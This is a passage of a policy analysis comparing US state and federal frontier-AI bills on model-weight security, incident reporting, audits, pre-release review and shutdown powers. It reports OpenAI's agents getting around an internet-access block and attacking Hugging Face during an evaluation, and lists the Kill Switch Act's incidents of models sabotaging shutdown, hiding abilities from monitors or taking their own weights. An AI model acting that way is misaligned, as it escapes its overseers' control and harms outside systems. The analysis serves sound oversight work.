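The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the Commerce Department had proposed for its reporting rule. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

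A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes no proper plan, breaks its own plan, lies about following it or fails to report an incident. But the legislature set no minimum for the cybersecurity practices. A developer could write that it protects its weights with passwords and access logs, and if it used both, California would have little basis for a fine.

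The meaning of "unreleased" could also be disputed. The example developer keeps its weights on private servers, but the public uses the model every day, so the developer might argue that it has released the model and can leave the weights out of the plan. The better reading is that weights stay unreleased until someone can download them, because the clause concerns the weights and not the chatbot.

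California law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy agency copied a model and used it to secretly read other governments' email, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would also have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

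California therefore depends on the developer's own staff to report that the company has broken its plan. The law protects employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has violated the law. Their reports could expose a blatant violation, but are less likely to reveal a forgotten copy of the weights that nobody on the safety staff knows about.

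The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats California's clause on model weights, including its injury condition, almost word for word. It also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor access to the necessary records and publish a redacted report. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement.

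New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the plan and audit |
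| Revenue threshold for the plan | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are already a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models in these states as elsewhere. If so, the national standard for securing model weights requires developers to have a written policy and follow it.

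### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Members circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with four parts, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

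On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to administer it and let the Attorney General sue developers that violate it. It would also create an emergency power to suspend dangerous models. Developers' other duties would depend on their size.

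| Category | Test | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The same, plus a published plan and registration | A yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
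| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The same, plus a response to each assessment | A licensed organisation that judges whether the plan is good enough |

The spending test covers some companies that the states miss. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but earned only $30 million a year would have to publish a plan under the FRONTIER Act, whereas California exempts it until its revenue passes $500 million. However, the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training costs fall enough that a company can build a dangerous model for $200 million, Congress would have to pass another law to bring that company's security plan under federal oversight.

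Neither measure had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Telling the government about a theft

The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting rules are much stronger than those in the state laws. The Act treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorised change or copying, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The developer must report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24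 hours.

In the example, a developer discovers in June that a foreign service copied its weights in March. Under the law as of December 2026, the developer would not have to tell anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report the incident within three days. This duty would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a published plan, and each day of delay could cost up to $1 million.

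Developers would also have to report losing control of a model, even if no injury resulted and they used the model only internally. This would close a gap in the White House's voluntary review system, which covers only models that developers plan to release. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, the definition would have affected when OpenAI had to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this the next day, so a July 23 deadline would not have sped up disclosure. But some agents had got around the block on internet access by May 26. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to notify Commerce roughly six weeks before the attack.

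Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the bill, used the OpenAI incident to argue for it, saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But developers would submit their incident reports confidentially. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President a yearly summary without company names. Under the bill, the government would have learned about Google's break-ins within days of Google discovering them, but the public might still have learned about them only when a newspaper reported them.

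Confidentiality keeps other attackers from learning about a weakness before the developer has fixed it. That reason for confidentiality mostly disappears after the fix, so the bill could require publication then.

### Auditing the plan

The bill's yearly audit for large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois. Suppose a developer commits in its plan to checking every three months who can read its model weights. The auditor reports a deviation if the records show only two checks that year, but passes the developer if all four took place. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether someone could steal the weights between checks.

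For very large developers, the bill would also require an "independent verification organisation", licensed by Commerce, to assess whether the plan and the company's actual practices reduce catastrophic risk enough. The organisation would report to Commerce at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them, and the organisation would have another week to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. Under the White House Accord, by comparison, auditors report to the company's board.

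The bill gives these organisations a good reason to check models carefully. One could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. But victims could sue a licensed organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, because a small testing firm could not pay for the damage from a billion-dollar cyberattack. With lawsuits so limited, Commerce's willingness to revoke licences becomes very important.

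Under the test that the organisations must apply, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and carries $8 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $300 million security upgrade would halve that harm. The upgrade would prevent $4 billion in expected harm, but the model passes without it. The test therefore allows more useful models to have worse security. A better test would be whether any further precaution would prevent more harm than it cost.

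Finding qualified organisations could also take a long time. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, which may be difficult for firms such as Irregular whose income comes from testing developers' models. The duty to hire an organisation would begin a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for clients, so it would never begin if Commerce licensed none.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has a similar weakness because it would build up the Commerce Department's testing office before making evaluations compulsory. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because only the assessment of adequacy would have to wait. Large developers would have to publish their plans and hire an ordinary auditor within a year of enactment, however slowly Commerce worked. Congress could address the remaining problem by setting a date after which Commerce's own staff must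 do the assessments if no private organisation has a licence.

Even without an assessment, officials would learn a lot from the plans. A developer could remove sensitive security details from the public version but would have to send Commerce the complete one, whereas California only requires the developer to keep the removed information for five years. Commerce could then compare how the leading companies guard their weights, which would help settle the debate over whether they spend too little on security. Commerce would have to guard the plans well, because descriptions of every developer's defences would be very attractive to a foreign spy agency.

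### The bargain over state law

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is what developers would get in return for these duties. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks and how developers manage them
- outside audits and assessments of that work
- incident reports.

States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate organisations that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The draft from June would have blocked state laws for three years, but the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date.

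The sponsors want to prevent what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork", and they argue that Congress needs to act soon. Peters said the window for getting AI policy right was closing. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but an important first step.

State officials have defended their laws by pointing to Congress's failure to act. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability" (Daily Herald). Newsom's argument is weaker once a federal framework exists, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Pritzker's argument would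 still apply if the federal law were weak or unenforced.

The House Democratic Commission on AI also opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a safety group faulted the draft for doing too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", and that preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

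The complaint about a patchwork is not very strong while only three states have such laws and the laws nearly match. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The sponsors can reasonably reply that the other 47 states may pass different laws. Illinois has already added an audit requirement that California dropped.

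Congress could also avoid much of the duplication without preempting state laws. Illinois must let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, if that law has similar rules on incident reports and audits. California can make a similar arrangement for incident reports. Under these provisions, a developer could meet several governments' reporting requirements by sending one report to the federal government. Preemption would also guarantee that no state could require more, which is very valuable to developers and is what critics object to.

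The clause would also free some companies from both state and federal requirements. It protects every AI developer from new state duties in the three areas, but the federal duty to publish a plan starts only at $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Suppose a company has trained one frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development. California requires that company to have a plan for securing its weights. The FRONTIER Act would not require a plan, and it could stop California from requiring one.

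The clause's effect on California depends on the word "new". A state could argue that obligations it imposed in 2025 are not new, so the bill preempts only later laws. But the bill also bars states from *enforcing* such obligations, and its sponsors promise one national standard, so a court might well decide that it preempts existing laws too. This is careless drafting for a clause that would probably determine whether three state laws survive.

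A state might still be able to set a security standard, such as requiring developers to keep model weights on isolated servers, since that doesn't clearly count as a disclosure, outside audit or incident reporting requirement. But the state would have trouble checking compliance, because the bill would block new requirements for outside assessments of how developers manage catastrophic risk.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for the federal penalties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warned that the June draft would let the federal government pause a state's case by filing its own. The FRONTIER Act keeps that rule but lets the state resume its case if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits.

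The bargain looks better for the security of model weights than the state laws it would replace. Developers would have to report every theft and face larger fines, and the biggest would also be assessed on whether their defences were adequate. The permanent ban on new state duties is hard to justify for a subject that changes this quickly. Restoring the June draft's three-year limit would force Congress to review the law.

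### Could the example developer be fined for weak security?

Suppose the example developer is large enough for the bill's top category. It writes an honest but poor plan and follows it exactly. The plan protects its weights with passwords and access logs, which is roughly RAND's SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs.

The yearly auditor would find that the developer had complied. The verification organisation would probably call the plan inadequate and recommend something like SL3. The developer would have to reply on time, and it could pay up to $1 million a day for ignoring the deadline or misrepresenting what it had done. But the bill lists no penalty for an inadequate plan, and none that clearly applies to a developer that replies on time but declines the advice. Commerce could require specific security measures in an emergency order only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

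If the developer promises SL3 but an engineering team leaves a second copy of the weights in ordinary cloud storage, the developer has broken its own plan, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year of violations could cost $365 million. If SL3 costs $100 million a year, complying is much cheaper. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation would be small by comparison, unless a court counted many violations.

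The bill could encourage vague plans, because a developer that promises less has less to comply with. The developer would still have some reasons to be specific. Business customers could read the public version, the verification organisation would criticise a vague plan, and the developer would have to publish a justification for any major change within 30 days. None of these pressures would create a legal duty to secure the weights.

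Section 3 of the bill comes close to creating that duty. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary must issue "minimum requirements" for developers' plans, and these must address the security of nonpublic weights. Commerce could try to use this power to make every plan meet SL3. The more natural reading of "minimum requirements" includes how good the protections have to be, though a developer might argue that the requirements govern only which topics a plan discusses.

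Enforcing the rules that Commerce writes under section 3 is the harder problem. The fine for a bad plan applies to a developer that "violates this section", meaning section 4, which has its own list of what a plan must contain and doesn't mention Commerce's rules. The government would argue that Congress can't have meant to let developers ignore minimums it made mandatory. The developer would answer that a court shouldn't impose a fine of $1 million a day by implication.

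The omission may be a drafting mistake, since the bill also refers to lettered subsections of a list of definitions that it numbers. If the sponsors meant to make the minimums enforceable, they could add a phrase to section 4 requiring each plan to meet them. The Attorney General could then sue to fine the example developer for weak security as well as for broken promises. Without that phrase, the developer could best limit its legal risk by promising very little.

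## Proposals for binding standards, review before release and shutdown orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would still write its own security plan. Other proposals would let the government make more of these decisions through three separate powers. A binding standard sets how well a developer must protect a model, even one it never releases. Review before release gives officials time to test a finished model and sometimes lets them keep it off the market. A shutdown order stops a model that is already running. An official who could only issue shutdown orders could turn off the example developer's chatbot but couldn't make the company move the model's weights to a safer server.

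Most sponsors have concentrated on review and shutdown. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of their bills.

### Standards for protecting model weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), the bill most directly concerned with the theft of AI technology, would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the technology against thieves, but it would not bind developers. A bipartisan group introduced the bill in June 2025. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the Senate version would have the playbook cover the protection of model weights, insider threats, network access and counterintelligence. The NSA would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment and again a year later.

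The NSA knows a lot about how foreign intelligence services break into networks, so its playbook could settle some of the disputes among RAND's experts over which defences would stop an attack by a leading state. But developers would not have to follow the playbook unless Congress directed an agency to enforce it, perhaps through the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements.

Some of the NSA's advice might have to stay secret even then. If the agency learned that a foreign intelligence service could break into a particular brand of network switch, for example, naming the switch in a public rule would tell that service that the NSA had found out. The rule could instead require developers to remove any equipment that the NSA identified to them privately, and give them a way to challenge the instruction.

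The closest proposal to a binding standard is a draft that Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan (2026) explains in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had published no text by mid-September.

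A duty of care could stay useful longer than a list of required defences, because what counts as reasonable changes as attackers improve. But it is vague, and the FTC's order against LabMD failed because it was vague. Suppose the commerce secretary asks the example developer to prove that it has met the duty, and the developer describes passwords and access logs, which is roughly RAND's SL1. The secretary replies that a reasonable developer would meet SL3. A judge would then have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop, unless Congress or the department had already specified them.

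The reported wording also leaves doubt about whether the duty covers weights. A company can design a chatbot carefully and still keep it on a badly protected server. Cruz has described the talks as concerning catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats, so the law might not cover the theft of a model used only to read other governments' email. The bill could remove most of the doubt with one sentence stating that reasonable precautions include protecting unreleased weights and weights that only the developer holds.

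### Review before release

In December 2024, five senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, an early proposal for compulsory review. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to an announcement from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said the office would have 50 technical experts and a head confirmed by the Senate.

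The bill combined testing with measures to protect models from foreign cyberattack, according to ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. This was sensible because if testing shows a model is dangerous, that is also a reason to guard its weights. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems and would fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists with security clearances and computers for classified work.

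The bill would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system without complying with the programme. The developer would comply by taking part and giving the department the information it requested, even if the tests went badly. The bill therefore makes review compulsory but does not clearly let officials reject a model.

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the New York Republican behind the Remote Access Security Act, announced the American AI Security Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is mainly about review. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that it would make developers give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

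### A 21-day review by the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed a similar review in July. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The developer would have to provide the weights and any software needed to run them.

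The bill covers a model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. This definition would include a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. It also makes the law hard to apply, because almost any capable model might qualify after enough retraining. A new AI Risk Board would develop tests to settle which capabilities count, but the bill does not expressly delay the duty to give access until the board has finished.

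Suppose the example developer plans to launch a model on March 22. It gives the NSA access on March 1, and on March 10 the agency finds that the model can write malicious code targeting power plants. The NSA can then send the developer what the bill calls "voluntary security guidance", but the developer can legally ignore it and launch on schedule. Warner's bill is therefore much stricter than Executive Order 14409 about access, but no stricter about release.

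If the developer launched on March 1 without telling the NSA, the Attorney General would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. If it did both in that time, it would owe nothing. Otherwise, it would then be fined at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. The bill sets no maximum, so a court might impose far more, but a company that expected the minimum could treat it as a cost of launching early.

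The bill's most difficult choice is to send model weights to the NSA. Testers who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards. But the NSA would then hold copies of several companies' best models, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them all from one place. The agency's record is a reason for caution, because the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world, used a hacking tool that researchers traced to the NSA. The bill calls for a secure testing environment but does not specify how secure it must be. Testing the weights inside the developer's own isolated network would avoid a second copy, although the NSA might not want a company to see its classified tests.

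The NSA also attacks foreign networks as part of its job. An early look at the best hacking models would help it defend American systems, but could also tempt it to use newly discovered software flaws before anyone fixed them. Warner's board would include people from other agencies and outside government, which offers some balance. But the board would write tests and best practices, including recommendations on cybersecurity and insider risk, and would not supervise the NSA's use of the models.

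### Who could say no?

The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would go further than these bills by letting the government block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

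On September 29, the day Trump signed the White House Accord, Cruz blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. He was also negotiating a draft that included a power to block releases, so blocking the bill does not show that he opposes all compulsory review.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Which models | Can officials stop a release? | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
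| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Only if the developer does not comply with the programme | At least $1 million a day | Referred to Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | Able, or modifiable, to pose serious risks | No, though the developer must give 21 days' access | At least $100,000 a day | Proposed July 2026 |
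| American AI Security Act | NSA | The most powerful | None reported | None reported | Introduced September 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Undecided | The most advanced | Yes, subject to court review | None reported | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

A power to block matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If officials find a dangerous flaw in a hosted chatbot after launch, the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It would make sense to give officials more time and a clearer power to refuse before a developer publishes weights than before it launches a hosted service. Warner's bill gives them 21 days in both cases.

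Review before release also starts too late for some risks. A spy can steal a model as soon as training produces something useful, perhaps months before release. Like the review system under Executive Order 14409, Warner's bill would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. To cover models that a developer doesn't plan to release, Congress would have to require a review before risky internal tests.

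### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to use that ability. The secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

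An order would require a finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by a model of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown systems
- loss of control, which includes a model getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

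*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one respect, because officials could act only after finding that one of the four incidents had already happened. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let Commerce act before the harm, but only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

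Parts of the list are also very broad. Loss of control covers a model that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which arguably includes an AI agent that reorganises the wrong folder. A secretary who wanted to stop a particular company's model could probably find an incident like this. The main protection is that the response must be proportionate, so a court might uphold an order to suspend one account but reject an order to shut down the whole service.

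A company would have two days after the secretary issued an order to ask for reconsideration. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the order would have no expiry date, so the model could stay offline until the secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. If orders expired after 30 days unless officials published new findings, the government would be under more pressure to justify a long shutdown.

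A company that ignored an order could owe penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. For other violations, such as failing to maintain a working switch, the maximum is $2 million a day.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). But the bill may not cover the best-known hack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because it happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. All four kinds of incident in the bill must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

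The government could answer that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports that argument, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". A second obstacle is that the bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the research model that did most of the hacking.

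Timing may explain the poor fit, since the published text has a drafting date of July 13, the last day of the attack and more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. The exclusion also has a good purpose. Developers deliberately test whether models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and they might run fewer of these tests if every bad result could lead to a federal order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover escapes by counting an incident once a model affects any system outside the test.

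The financial thresholds could leave gaps too. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and to systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices fell by a quarter over the next year, computation that now costs $120 million would cost $90 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model even though it was no safer. CISA could correct this in its required annual update of the definitions, but it would have to notice the problem itself.

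### Can anyone rely on a kill switch?

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a scenario in which an AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. It dismisses such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy.

Lieu answers the charge of science fiction by saying that models have already hacked companies. That is a good reply, but the sponsors also need to address how a shutdown switch would work in the imagined lockout. If the same passwords control the switch and the model's servers, the switch could fail when the company most needs it. CISA could require a separate control, such as staff who can physically cut the power, and make companies test it. The bill leaves those details to the rules, and the shutdown standards that CISA must publish within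 180 days would be voluntary.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says it closes a gap because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). He is right about the gap. Requiring companies to build and test a kill switch might be more useful than the power to order them to use it, because in most emergencies the company's own staff will see the problem first.

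A sudden shutdown could also hurt people. If hospitals used a model to sort incoming patients, turning it off without warning might cause more harm than the original fault. When writing its rules, CISA would have to consider this risk and gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. A company that kept an earlier version ready could obey an order quickly without cutting off the hospitals.

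A developer ordered to shut down a model can turn off its own servers, but not copies it doesn't control, such as a published model on someone else's computer or a stolen one in a foreign data centre.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and banks

Supporters of binding rules often compare frontier AI with other dangerous industries. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life science research. It uses the comparison to argue that the law should require incident handling after a model is deployed. The comparison can also help in designing a security standard, although each industry resembles AI development in different ways.

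The best example of how to write the standard comes from nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and training, and keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, mock attackers test the plant's guards. A comparable AI rule would be based on RAND's categories of attacker, and a hired team would test compliance by trying to steal the model weights.

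The comparison with nuclear reactors fails for the greatest threat to frontier developers, attacks by foreign governments. NRC rules do not require a reactor's owner to defend against attacks by an enemy foreign government, because that is the military's job. The military cannot keep every foreign hacker out of a developer's servers, so an AI standard would have to cover at least some state attacks or leave out the most capable thieves. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, whereas developers release new models several times a year. Congress could address this by licensing the data centre instead of each model, since the building and its network change more slowly.

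**Pathogen laboratories** hold dangerous bacteria that a thief can copy by taking a tiny sample and growing more. The laboratory may not notice that anything is missing. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins to register, accept inspections and immediately report a theft or loss. The FBI screens everyone who has access.

Congress could offer AI developers a background check like the one the FBI runs for pathogen laboratories, covering the few people who can read the weights. This would help with the staff vetting that the draft SL5 standard calls for. But the FBI's check is much lighter than a security clearance, so it might catch a person with a criminal record but miss a careful spy. The pathogen programme also depends on a list of known organisms. Officials can list anthrax before a laboratory orders it, but they may not know how dangerous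 a new AI model is until someone tests it.

**Bank supervision** is one model for continuous oversight of AI developers. Government examiners work full time with the largest banks and can see nonpublic records. A regulator can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice even if no rule specifically forbids it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes resident examiners for AI and a hazard scale. An examiner based at a developer could notice a forgotten copy of a model's weights that a yearly auditor would miss.

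Some bank regulators charge banks for supervision, and a similar fee on AI developers could pay for examiners without relying on yearly appropriations from Congress. But giving examiners access to a company does not by itself make the company fix its problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act. AI examiners would also have only a few serious incidents to learn from, while bank examiners have long experience of how banks fail. For the first few years, AI examiners would probably be better at checking known defences than at judging whether an unfamiliar model was safe.

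### The stolen weights under the strictest proposal

In the earlier example, a foreign intelligence service copies the developer's best model in March, and the developer finds out in June. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft is the strictest proposal to test against this theft, because it would combine a continuing duty with a power to block models. Suppose the final law includes everything the negotiators were considering and clearly covers the protection of weights.

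The law might prevent the theft if the commerce secretary asked the developer for proof of its precautions in January, found them inadequate and got them fixed by March. The request would have to be unusually well timed, and the department's AI testing office is very small. Even if the developer reached SL3 in time, a top-priority operation by a capable state could probably still succeed.

Nothing in the reported terms would help the developer discover the theft sooner. Testing the model before release would reveal its capabilities but not who had copied it. The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline would start only after the developer had found the theft.

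Once the theft was discovered, the government might penalise the developer for failing to take reasonable precautions. Blocking the model's release would not affect the thief, and could deprive defenders of a tool that the thief already had. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a model that gets hold of its own weights but does not list theft by an outsider, and a shutdown order would shut down only the developer's copy.

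A standard requiring RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data could have changed the outcome, because the limit could have slowed the copying of a one-terabyte model to about three months. A spy who started on March 15 would have finished on June 16, so a developer that noticed the copying on June 1 could have cut the connection before the spy had the whole file.

A thief might first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, and finish in early April. To keep the three-month delay, the developer would have to cut the limit by three quarters, leaving less capacity for customers' answers.
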